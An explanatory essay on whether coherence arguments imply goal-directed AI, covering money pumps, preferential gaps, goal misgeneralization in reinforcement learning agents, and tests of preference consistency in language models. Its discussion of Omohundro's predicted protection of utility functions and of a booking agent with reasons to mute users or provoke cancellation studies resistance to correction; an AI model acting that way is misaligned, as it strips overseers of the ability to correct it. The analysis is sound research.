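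In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) used this kind of reasoning to predict that advanced systems would try to make their actions approximate rational economic behaviour, and that almost all of them would protect their utility functions from modification as a result. Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation in complicated problems. But he argues that a machine much more intelligent than we are will look coherent to us, because we will probably be unable to detect any inconsistency it fails to remove.

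### A utility function for any behaviour

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that coherence, taken alone, predicts almost nothing. Let *h* be everything an agent has observed and done so far, and let *a* be a possible next action. Define

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the agent would in fact take action *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

Any behaviour maximises some utility function, because one can be defined that gives the highest score to whatever the agent does at each step. A robot that twitches at random maximises a function that values exactly those twitches. Similarly, the victim of the money pump is coherent if it wanted C at noon, B at one o'clock and A at two, and thought that sequence was worth the 3 it paid. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts Shah's conclusion that coherence does not logically require goal-directed behaviour.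 It adds that the arguments apply only to things that have preferences.

Shah's construction works because it treats an entire history as an outcome. If an agent cares only about the final state of the world, paying to get back to where it started is a waste. The theorem does not specify which kind of outcome an agent cares about, so anyone predicting a machine's behaviour from its coherence must first assume something about its utility function.

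*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but maintains that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. That connection may be simplicity. The utility function for the twitching robot has to list every twitch, so it is no shorter than a record of the robot's behaviour and doesn't help predict the next move. The goal of winning, by contrast, explains a chess program's moves in millions of positions. A short utility function that fits a wide range of behaviour is good evidence that the system is pursuing something. But we can find this out only by studying the system, not just from knowing that it is capable.

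Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker claim than the one Shah attacked: pressure towards coherence is also pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, which Grace defines as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. A coherent agent could in principle do anything, but an agent that is becoming coherent starts with the preferences it already has. If its preferences among apples, bananas and cherries form a cycle, the obvious repair is to drop one of them. It would be strange for the agent to start valuing the cycling itself instead. AI Impacts also writes of a "coherence force", and allows that it may be weak.

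Other defenders appeal to training. Suppose developers reward a trading agent for what it holds at the end of each episode. A policy that goes once round the cycle finishes with 97, and a policy that ignores the trader finishes with 100. Training will favour the second policy even if the first is coherent in Shah's sense, because a preference for circular trades earns no reward. Natural selection would similarly remove an animal that spent its energy walking between three water holes without drinking.

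This answers Shah's example of the circular trader, but only by adding the premise that the agent is rewarded for outcomes. Outcomes mattered to the agent because the developers based its reward on final holdings. If they had rewarded its manner of acting, such as politeness to the trader, the result might have been quite different. Shah does not deny that people are likely to build goal-directed systems, since they want machines that get things done, but he objects to deriving this from the theorem. The added premise depends on what developers choose to reward rather than on intelligence, though it is often true because much current training rewards outcomes, such as a program that passes its tests.

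### Agents that cannot rank everything

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem shows what defenders of coherence arguments had claimed, that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be described as maximising expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about dominated strategies. The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky had pointed to as the real argument, is about them, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. No utility function can represent incomplete preferences, so defenders of the argument need a reason to think that capable agents will have complete ones.

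An agent that has to choose between two options can still have incomplete preferences, because it can lack a preference without being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two ten-dollar notes will prefer either one if you add a dollar to it. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when you add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. The person picks one in the end, perhaps arbitrarily, but has not judged the two to be equally good.

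A trader can try to exploit the gap. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar. It swaps them for the album, since it does not prefer what it has, and then swaps the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar overall. Unlike the agent with circular preferences, it could have refused either swap without acting against any preference. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option that is strictly worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, it will then refuse the egg alone and keep the album.

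Thornley shows that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers to come. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule would make it act against its preferences only if it forbade B, for being worse than A, and left the agent with C, which it likes less than B. But by transitivity, C would then also be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw a choice between two options worse than A would have kept A.

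Shah replied with a small theorem of the kind in dispute. If an agent states what it would pay for every possible swap and nobody can money-pump it, its preferences cannot form a cycle. He accepted that requiring a price for every swap already assumes completeness. Thornley answered that ruling out cycles is far from enough to show that the agent maximises expected utility.

Gustafsson's defence of completeness relies on the principle that what is rational at any point depends only on the options still open to the agent. Thornley's rule breaks this principle, because the agent refuses the egg alone on the grounds that it earlier turned down the egg plus a dollar. Thornley replies that the coherence argument is meant to predict what advanced machines will do. A machine that can avoid losses by remembering what it turned down may well do so, whether or not philosophers would call that rational.

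The reply is good, but the rule does require memory. The researcher John Wentworth has suggested a simpler policy of trading only for something strictly better. An agent that follows it will never swap the egg and a dollar for the egg alone. But if it starts with the egg alone and must first trade for the album to get the egg and a dollar, it will refuse that first trade and miss the improvement. Thornley has shown that an agent with gaps in its preferences can be competent, but there is some reason to doubt that training would leave such gaps in place, because a reward puts every result on one numerical scale.

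### Whether coherence is worth its cost

The philosopher Adam Bales argues that money pumps support all of the conditions except continuity, and that a capable agent may have more important things to do than satisfy the conditions. An agent violates continuity if it refuses to accept any risk of some terrible outcome, however small. Such an agent might pay a penny to remove a 10% risk, and would pay the same penny to remove a risk of one in a billion. That may be odd, but the penny removes a real risk, so the agent isn't guaranteed to end up worse off.

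Immunity to money pumps also has limited value. Traders can exploit an agent's circular preferences only if they know about them, have the right goods and want to take advantage. A fraudster using false information, or an investor who understands the market better, can take money from even a perfectly coherent agent. Pursuing coherence also has drawbacks. Exact maximisation of expected utility is computationally intractable when the agent's picture of the world is detailed, and effort spent removing inconsistencies could instead go into teaching the agent finance. Bales adds that an intelligent agent draws finer distinctions, which give it more ways to contradict itself.

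Bales gives company boards as an example of successful decision-makers that remain exploitable. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, while Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each director is consistent, but by two votes to one the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Many boards vote by majority even though companies face fierce competition. The comparison with AI is suggestive at best, because boards mostly compete with other boards that vote the same way, and they have reasons for voting, such as fairness between shareholders, that an AI developer may not share.

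Training might leave some inconsistencies alone because removing them would barely improve the average result. If a cycle lowers the result by 3 but turns up in only one episode in ten thousand, removing it raises the average by 0.0003. A change that improves every episode by 0.01 raises the average more than thirty times as much. Training will tend to make that change first and may never remove the cycle.

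Bales accepts that development could push systems towards approximate maximisation, especially in situations that they often meet or that carry a serious risk of exploitation. This is fairly close to Omohundro's forecast, which was also about approximation. Defenders can also cite the hospital example, in which poor allocation leads to avoidable deaths each time a budget is set, even without a hostile trader. The pressure should therefore be greatest on a system that repeatedly divides scarce resources to achieve a measured result, and much weaker for choices that are rare in training or that nobody scores. Researchers can directly measure how consistent language models have become.

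### Paperclips and staples

Even if a capable agent does satisfy every condition, it need not be single-minded. Suppose two agents each have 100 to spend, and paperclips and staples both cost 1. The first agent's utility is the number of paperclips, *p*, so it buys 100 paperclips and no staples. The second agent's utility is

*U* = √*p* + √*s*, where *p* + *s* = 100.

Another paperclip adds about 1/(2√*p*) to the agent's utility and another staple adds about 1/(2√*s*). If these amounts differ, the agent can gain by buying more of one and less of the other. They are equal when *p* = *s* = 50, which gives a utility of 2√50, or about 14.1. Buying 90 paperclips and 10 staples would give about 12.6, and buying only paperclips would give 10.

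The agents also respond differently to a change in price. If the price of a paperclip rises to 2, the first agent still spends everything on paperclips and gets 50. The second agent now does best with four staples for every paperclip, so it buys about 17 paperclips and 67 staples. Both have complete, transitive preferences, and neither is vulnerable to a money pump.

If maximising *U* is enough to make the second agent single-minded, then every coherent agent is single-minded, including one that cares about a thousand different things.

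### From coherence to persistence and correction

The coherence argument gives some support to the idea that goals persist. Suppose an agent starts with staples, prefers paperclips on Mondays and staples on Tuesdays, and pays 1 each day to swap what it has. By Tuesday evening it has its staples back and has spent 2, although its preferences on each day were consistent. Bales notes that a democracy can reverse its own decisions in the same way when governments change. An agent that foresees such a change in its preferences, and cares on Monday about what it will have on Wednesday, has a reason to prevent the change, as Omohundro expected. But he allowed for exceptional systems that would want to modify their utility functions, and the promise-making machines that Miller and colleagues describe are examples.

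The argument does not support single-mindedness, but having several aims does not make an agent harmless. With 10,000 to spend, the second agent above would buy 5,000 paperclips and 5,000 staples, and nothing else. It does value extra money less as its budget grows. Another 1 is worth about 0.07 to it when it has 100 and about 0.007 when it has 10,000, whereas the agent that counts paperclips values every extra 1 equally. If breaking a rule to get more money lowers each agent's utility by a fixed amount, the agent with diminishing returns will sooner reach the point where breaking the rule isn't worth it. This difference comes from the shape of the utility function, which the theorem does not determine.

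An agent can coherently accept correction and still have a reason to interfere with it. Suppose the flight-booking agent gets a utility of 10 for booking the ticket if the user never cancels, 0 for booking it after a cancellation, and *x* for stopping when told. If *x* is above 0, it will stop when told. But if *x* is 8, a cancellation lowers its utility by 2, so it has a reason to mute the user's messages as long as muting lowers its utility by less than 2. If *x* is 12, it has a reason to provoke the user into cancelling. It is indifferent to cancellation only if *x* is exactly 10, and even then a slightly better ticket could give it a reason to prevent one. The designers could penalise muting, but such penalties would cover only the kinds of interference they had thought of.

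Coherence therefore does not make an agent refuse correction, but an agent with complete preferences will nearly always have some preference about whether it is corrected. Thornley's objection matters most here, because an agent with a preferential gap between finishing the booking and having it cancelled need not prefer either, even if the ticket is slightly better. It would lack the usual reason to interfere with the user's messages, though it would still need a further rule to prevent it from interfering arbitrarily.

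## Does more varied training loosen the goals of reinforcement learning agents?

More varied training does not necessarily loosen an agent's goals. Whether a coherent agent is single-minded depends on the shape of its utility function, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not specify. In a trained agent, training determines that shape. Broad training could produce broad aims, because an agent that has met many situations has had more chances to learn that no single thing always matters. Researchers have tested parts of this idea on small agents that play simple games. Depending on what varied, varied training corrected an agent's goal, gave it additional goals or made its goal replaceable, and an agent can pursue a corrected or replaceable goal as rigidly as any other.

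### An agent that runs past the coin

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin, which is always at the far right in the standard game. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 such levels, then moved the coin to random places it could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles well, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

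This is the best-known case of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a proxy goal in situations unlike those of training. The proxy earned reward in training because it usually coincided with the intended goal, as when reaching the right-hand end in CoinRun always meant reaching the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) also require that the agent can still achieve the intended goal in the new setting. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random has lost its abilities, which is a different failure. They use "goal" only for a task that the agent's behaviour accomplishes well, so the agent need not represent the goal internally.

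An agent can score well without pursuing the intended goal. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that only cycled between moving right, jumping right and moving right-down collected the coin in 55.50% by bumping into it. The trained agent's small advantage could easily come from its skill at avoiding monsters and pits rather than from pursuing coins. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, they made the coin invisible, and an agent with standard training scored almost the same as before.

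It is also unclear exactly which proxy the agent had learnt. Its network has two outputs, an "actor" that chooses the next move and a "critic" that estimates how much reward lies ahead. In a later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues report that the critic's estimate was much higher near the end wall than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. An actor aiming for the wall should have stopped there, but when they made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The agent's apparently single-minded pursuit of a destination may therefore have been closer to a habit of moving right.

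### Which kind of variety matters

Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin in a random position in 1, 2, 5 or 10% of levels. The more often the coin moved in training, the less often the agent ran to the end without it. Moving the coin in only 2% of levels made a large difference, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes that share as enough to prevent the failure. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of the level learnt to collect them anywhere.

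The original CoinRun agent also had varied training, with 100,000 different arrangements of platforms and enemies, but none of them separated the coin from the end of the level. Koch and colleagues list varied training as a precondition for goal misgeneralization, since an agent that has seen only a few levels tends to memorise sequences of moves and then fails at everything when the level changes. The varied terrain gave the CoinRun agent general skill but did not correct its goal, so it could pursue the wrong goal in levels it had never seen.

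Moving the coin did not make the agent less single-minded either. It replaced "go right" with "get the coin", a more accurate goal but just as narrow. None of these experiments offered the agent anything else of value, so they could not show whether it would give up a coin for something more important.

In other games, a more accurate goal can make an agent look more flexible. Shah and colleagues built a small grid world in which an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. The sensible strategy is to collect shields while monsters are present and apples once they are gone. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent trained only on 25-step episodes learnt to favour shields. When run for 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, and so gathered fewer apples. An agent trained on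 100-step episodes had met situations without monsters. It switched to apples at the right time because its goal was more accurate, and it behaved almost identically to an agent trained on the full 200 steps.

The shields were only a means of getting apples safely, but the agent with short training treated them as valuable in themselves. Koch and colleagues saw the same behavior in a maze where an agent earns reward only by opening chests and uses up a key on each. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent detoured to gather every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

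### Why a proxy goal survives

Shah and colleagues illustrate the underlying problem with an assistant that learns to book flights by watching a customer called Alice. It gives each flight a score,

score = *a* × price + *b* × stops + *c* × night,

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise, and looks for numbers *a*, *b* and *c* that reproduce her choices. Alice's own numbers are −1, −5 and −3: she likes low prices, dislikes night flights and strongly dislikes stops. In both of the examples the assistant sees, the only non-stop flight leaves at night, and Alice takes it. The numbers 1, −5 and 2 explain both choices equally well, but they describe someone who enjoys paying more and flying at night.

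A thousand more examples of the same kind would not help, but one choice between a non-stop day flight at a price of 5 and a non-stop night flight at 7 would be enough. Alice's numbers give these flights scores of −5 and −10, so she would take the day flight. With the mistaken numbers, the scores are 5 and 9, so the night flight ranks higher.

Even when such revealing examples do occur in training, they may be too rare to matter. Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse this case mathematically. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy with a high average score over the training levels, and because training is never perfect, it may settle for one slightly below the best. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, training accepts any policy within 0.02 of the best average, and only 1% of levels expose the proxy, meaning that pursuing the proxy there costs reward. A policy that always follows the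 proxy loses nothing on the other 99%. Even if it loses everything on the exposing levels, its average shortfall is at most

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01,

which is within the tolerance. Now suppose that after training, 90% of the levels the agent meets are exposing ones, and that following the proxy costs more than 0.5 on each. The average shortfall is then more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Their first theorem generalises this. Whenever the share of exposing levels is no larger than the tolerance, some policy that training would accept pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and does badly by the true goal. The theorem establishes only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on what the network learns most easily.

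Their proposed remedy is to judge a policy by its worst level instead of its average. They measure this with regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the score the policy gets. For a policy π and a level θ,

regret(π, θ) = max *V*(π′, θ) − *V*(π, θ),

where *V* is the expected score and the maximum is over all possible policies π′. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level and has no regret at all. Any policy within 0.02 of that ideal therefore loses at most 0.02 on *every* level, however rare, and so at most 0.02 on any mixture of them. This is their second theorem. The policy that follows the proxy has a regret above 0.5 on the exposing levels, so minimax training rejects it.

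Selecting training mazes for high regret works better here than selecting them for low scores. If a wall completely surrounds the cheese in a maze, every policy scores zero, and an agent learns nothing from training there. The maze's regret is also zero, so selecting for high regret excludes it.

The guarantee holds only if developers can create situations that expose the proxy and reward the right behaviour in them, although they need not know in advance what the proxy is. Both conditions are easy to meet in a maze, but much harder for an assistant whose mistakes depend on events that nobody foresaw. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learnt to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and concluded that she wanted to meet friends in restaurants. Its training would not have distinguished this from meeting them wherever she preferred.

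### Searching for the levels that expose a proxy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas on a simulated mouse in randomly generated mazes. In one game, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. The third game was a version of keys and chests. The researchers varied the share of exposing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested each agent on 256 exposing levels.

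The standard method, domain randomization, draws training levels from a fixed distribution. In the corner game and in keys and chests, agents trained this way pursued the proxy until about 10% of training levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the dish game, 1% was enough. The threshold in CoinRun was 2%, so no particular percentage is safe across games.

The alternative methods add a program that tries to find the levels where the agent's regret is highest. One method, a form of prioritised level replay, stores these levels and trains the agent on them again. Another, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the stored levels to produce more like them. In the corner game, agents trained with any of these methods went to the cheese when only 1% of the original levels exposed the proxy, and some methods worked with even smaller shares.

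Calculating regret requires the best possible score on each level. When the researchers supplied this score by solving each maze exactly, ACCEL was highly robust in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was exposing. In practice, developers usually have to estimate it from the agent's best score so far. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in keys and chests. High scores are hard to reach by chance on that game's exposing levels, so the estimate is too low and understates the agent's regret. The method can then direct training away from the levels that would have corrected the goal.

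When no levels that exposed the failure existed at the start, the methods had none to replay. ACCEL could still prevent the failure if its random changes created such levels. The experiments support a specific form of variety, one that keeps producing situations in which the agent's current behaviour is wrong.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the CoinRun agent without giving it any rewards in the new levels. Their company's algorithm examined 50 levels with moved coins and produced two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent trained without the human choice, to maximise the average of the two candidates, collected it in 65.42%. This second agent was less single-minded than the original because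 it gave weight to both goals that its training might have been intended to teach. The result comes from a single game and a proprietary method, but it shows that uncertainty about a goal can produce an agent with more than one aim.

### Goals that outlast later training

CoinRun agents train on one goal, but developers of larger systems often train a model on several objectives in turn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used eight-by-eight mazes to study what happens to the earlier objectives. Each maze contained an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The agent saw the maze as an image, received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step.

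Brown and Young trained one agent on each of 12 goal objects, which combined three colours with four shapes. They then trained eight copies of each agent further, one on each of the eight red or black objects. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in all. They put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. For these tests they added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran 100 episodes for each pair.

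Nothing in this training required an agent to have consistent preferences between pairs of objects. Brown and Young checked for them by giving each object a score *s* and assuming that

P(the agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*A − *s*B)).

Under this formula, the odds multiply, so if an agent chooses A over B three times as often as the reverse, and B over C twice as often, it should choose A over C six times as often, or about 86% of the time. The researchers estimated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a distracting second object in the maze, the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties, compared with 50% for guessing.

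These agents had fairly high preference coherence, even though no trader had ever exploited them and their rewards had never depended on consistency. This is probably because the network responds to colours and shapes, and an object's appeal is roughly the sum of the appeal of its features. Any agent that chooses by adding up such values will rank objects consistently. This source of coherence is much simpler than the one in money-pump arguments, and it gives no reason to expect the agent to defend its preferences.

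The agents' earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly favoured blue things and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on red crosses. Brown and Young found the same pattern across all the agents trained in two stages. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it relatively little about the new one. An agent that moved from red diamonds to red crosses came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses from the start.

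Brown and Young explain both effects with a simple model of learning. Training on an object raises its total value to a target and divides the increase among its features. Suppose the target is 10, every feature starts at 0, and all features are equally easy to learn.

| Training | Blue | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
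| Red diamond, then red cross | 0 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

In the second row, the red cross shares neither color nor shape with the blue diamond, so training on it doesn't change the values of blue and diamond. In the third, red is already worth 5 when the second stage begins. The red cross is therefore only 5 short of its target, and half of that is added to red.

The full model allows some features to be easier to learn than others. In these mazes, shape generally mattered more than colour. Crosses were the most prominent feature, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, was the least prominent. On one measure, the model correctly predicted the agents' favourite in 88% of pairs that were not near-ties. A version based only on the last stage of training was correct in 77%, which is good evidence that earlier training had a lasting effect. A version that included both goals but not their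 order was correct in 87%, so order had a much smaller effect overall.

The agents described above kept their old preference because the second stage never put the old object in the maze, so they never lost reward by going after it. Their persistence is therefore not evidence of resistance to training. In Brown and Young's model, adding a distracting object to the maze lowers the value of that object's features, so including blue diamonds as distractors in the second stage should weaken the preference for them. As in CoinRun, further training corrects a goal only if it includes situations where pursuing that goal loses reward.

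Agents trained on more distinct features pursued more kinds of object. Agents with one stage of training usually ignored most unfamiliar objects, while those with more varied training were more likely to pursue them. Some of this could be due to longer training, since a second stage doubles the number of steps. Even so, this is the clearest case here of variety making agents less single-minded, and it did so by adding goals. An agent might pursue both blue diamonds and red crosses, for example, when its developers may have wanted it to stop pursuing diamonds.

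Brown and Young trained each agent only once, which makes individual cases less reliable than averages over many. *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization* shows that repeating the same training with a different random seed can change which of two objects an agent prefers. It follows up a maze experiment by Koch and colleagues in which an agent trained on yellow gems preferred a yellow star to a red gem. Across more than 1,000 training runs in a simplified version, the preference depended on which colour channel of the image the agent had learnt to use to detect its goal, and that choice was arbitrary.

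### Goals that arrive as an input

All the agents so far had to infer their goal from rewards and then kept it in every new maze. Another approach is to tell the agent its goal each time. In 2021, DeepMind trained agents in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world that generates a vast range of terrains and games. Each agent received a view of the world and a description of its current goal, such as being near a certain object or staying out of another player's sight. DeepMind's 2023 adaptive agent also had to discover hidden rules by trial and error. DeepMind's later SIMA agents take instructions in ordinary language across many video games.

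A fixed preference for purple cubes would be little help to an XLand agent, because the next game may require it to avoid them. Such variety makes the agent's skills general and lets whoever writes the description set its immediate goal. This differs from moving the coin in CoinRun, where every agent still had one goal, and from Brown and Young's second stage, which added a goal to the existing one.

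An agent that can be given different goals may still pursue each one single-mindedly. If the goal's description mentions only the cube, the agent has no reason to avoid knocking over other objects on the way. Receiving a new goal at the start of each game is also not the same as being open to correction. An agent that has always kept the same goal until the end of a game has had no practice at giving one up halfway, so researchers test this separately in language model agents.

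An agent can also learn the wrong rule for where its goal comes from. Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a three-dimensional world that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode. In training, a partner often demonstrated the right order. The agent learnt to copy the partner and to remember the order after the partner had gone, so in effect the partner supplied its goal. The researchers then paired it with a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner skilfully around the obstacles, collecting repeated penalties, and did far worse than it would have done by moving at random. It could observe its own rewards, so it had the information to notice the mistake.

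That agent readily changed its route but never stopped relying on its partner. As its creators suggested, training it with a wider range of partners, including unreliable ones, might have taught it when to stop copying.

A written instruction is less ambiguous than a demonstration, but other cues can still override it. Shah and colleagues told Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to give the answer to a sum once it knew all the values. They also gave it ten example conversations in which the computer works out a sum such as *j* + *o* − 6 by first asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled one or three unknowns well, but when the sum was 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. Gopher had no reinforcement learning on the task and is now a very old model, so this result shows only that an explicit instruction doesn't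 guarantee that a system will adopt the intended goal.

### From mazes to larger systems

Brown and Young's network has 4.8 million parameters, starts with random values for them, and learns only how to move through mazes. A language model learns about a wide range of human aims before it receives any reward, so it might already understand what a coin is for and need much less evidence to work out that the coin is the goal of the game. Koch and colleagues suggest that a larger network may be less prone to goal misgeneralization when the true goal is hard to predict, because it can model that goal better. None of the experiments above compares larger agents with smaller ones, so they provide evidence about the effect of training but only indirect evidence about the effect of capability.

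The numbers are unlikely to carry over either. Even among simple games, the share of revealing levels that an agent needed ranged from about 1% to 10%, and whether an agent preferred colour or shape could depend on the random seed. Shah and colleagues point out that they and others designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

The reasoning about evidence does carry over to larger networks. If two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training, no reward can favour one over the other. A larger system may tend to interpret its training better, but it still has to rely on that tendency wherever training doesn't settle which goal to pursue. Richard Ngo and other AI safety researchers have warned that methods which make abilities generalise better, without doing the same for goals, could make matters worse. Abdel Sadek and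 colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that more capable systems should also be better at finding the rare situations in which an agent goes wrong, so developers could use them to improve its training.

One of Shah and colleagues' experiments shows how an agent's growing ability can create a situation it was not prepared for. The agent earned a point for each tree it cut down, and trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. It learnt continuously, with no separate test. At first it was so clumsy that getting better at cutting helped it both to cut sustainably and to cut as fast as possible. As it improved, it cleared nearly all the trees, and its reward collapsed. After a long period of very low reward, it learnt to leave trees standing when few remained, and both the trees and its reward recovered. In another version, the researchers set the minimum rate of regrowth to zero.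 The agent cut down every tree, and none grew back for it to learn from.

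## Do more capable language models have more consistent preferences?

On simple tests, language models that score higher on benchmarks make fewer contradictory choices between pairs of options, and a single ranking predicts their choices better. Stricter tests still find many inconsistencies in recent models, and the largest model in a family is not always the most consistent. These tests all measure preference coherence, which money-pump arguments predict that capable systems will approach. Here, a model "prefers" one option to another if it tends to choose it, whether or not it has feelings about either.

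### From forced choices to scores

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. For each pair, they labelled the outcomes A and B, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to answer with only the letter. *Utility Engineering* reports 500 outcomes, but Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), who reused the list in *Incoherent Values?*, count 510.

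A model's answer may depend on which option comes first (position bias), so the researchers asked each question ten times in each order. If a model chooses the kayak over a coffee mug nine times out of ten when the kayak comes first and seven times out of ten when it comes second, its win rate for the kayak is 16 out of 20, or 80%. A model that always answers "A" picks each item ten times, so its win rate is 50%.

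To turn win rates into scores, the researchers used a random utility model. This treats each outcome as having an average score μ and a spread σ. At every choice, each outcome's score varies randomly around its average, following a bell curve, and the outcome with the higher score wins. The version they used, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, gives

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²)),

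where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *z*. If the kayak has an average score of 1, the mug has 0 and both have a spread of 1, the formula gives Φ(1/√2), so the kayak should win about 76% of the time.

A computer adjusts the averages and spreads until the predicted win rates match the observed ones as closely as possible. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the scores to 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, concentrating on outcomes with similar scores. They then used the scores to predict the model's choices on other pairs. Scores fitted to random answers would do no better than guessing, so accurate predictions are evidence that the model's choices follow a ranking.

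### The trend with benchmark scores

Mazeika and colleagues measured three aspects of coherence. They measured completeness as the average share of answers that went to the more popular option in each pair. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study, averaged 90.3%. A program that answered at random averaged 58.7% rather than 50%, because twenty random answers seldom split exactly ten and ten. To measure transitivity, they looked for cycles among sets of three outcomes. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of these sets, but for the largest models the share was below 1%. Finally, the fitted scores predicted GPT-4o's choice in 92.0% of the pairs kept for testing, compared with 50.3% for the random program.

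All three measures improved with scale. The accuracy of the fitted scores had a correlation of 0.76 with results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. More capable models also came closer to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem's description of choice under risk, because their score for a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was closer to the average score of its possible outcomes. The size of the gap between these two scores had a correlation of −0.87 with MMLU results.

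The completeness measure is weaker evidence than the other two. Someone who cannot rank a Fabergé egg against a wedding album will still answer "A" or "B" if forced to, so a forced choice does not distinguish a preferential gap from indifference. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference by always giving the same letter. For instance, GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever was listed first, but chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. That pattern fits a preferential gap just as well. Raising the sum slightly, say from $3,000 to $3,100, would help distinguish the two.

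They also found that averaging over both orders of the options made the fitted scores much better at predicting choices. This is good evidence that position bias can hide an underlying ranking, but it does not show that the bias reflects indifference, because averaging would also cancel a habit of answering "A" that had nothing to do with indifference.

The rankings given by GPT-4o and its smaller version otherwise changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, relabelled the options or put a long software task before the questions. But the trend comes from comparing published models, so differences in age and post-training could also explain it.

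### Models that must do the task they choose

A language model that says it would choose a kayak will never receive one, so its answer has no consequences for it. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models act on their choices. In one experiment, a model picked one of two questions, mostly from Quora, and then answered it. In another, it chose between two professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark covering 44 occupations, and started work. To save money, the researchers cut off its work after 300 tokens, or fragments of words, without telling it beforehand.

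Economists use similar designs because people choose more carefully when the result affects them. It is less clear that doing a dull task leaves a language model worse off. Even so, the choice had a consequence in the experiment, and the options resembled the work that models do.

Wang and colleagues scored the options with the Bradley–Terry model, a random utility model whose formula is the one that Brown and Young used to score objects in their mazes. They added a term α for position bias:

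P(the model chooses the first option) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*first − *s*second + α)).

When α is zero, two equally attractive options each win half the time. A large positive α means the first option usually wins even if its score is somewhat lower.

This correction applies to the scores but not to the count of cycles. The researchers presented the options in random order and counted cycles in the uncorrected choices. A model that always chose the first option would therefore produce cycles in about a quarter of all sets of three options, even though it was following a simple rule.

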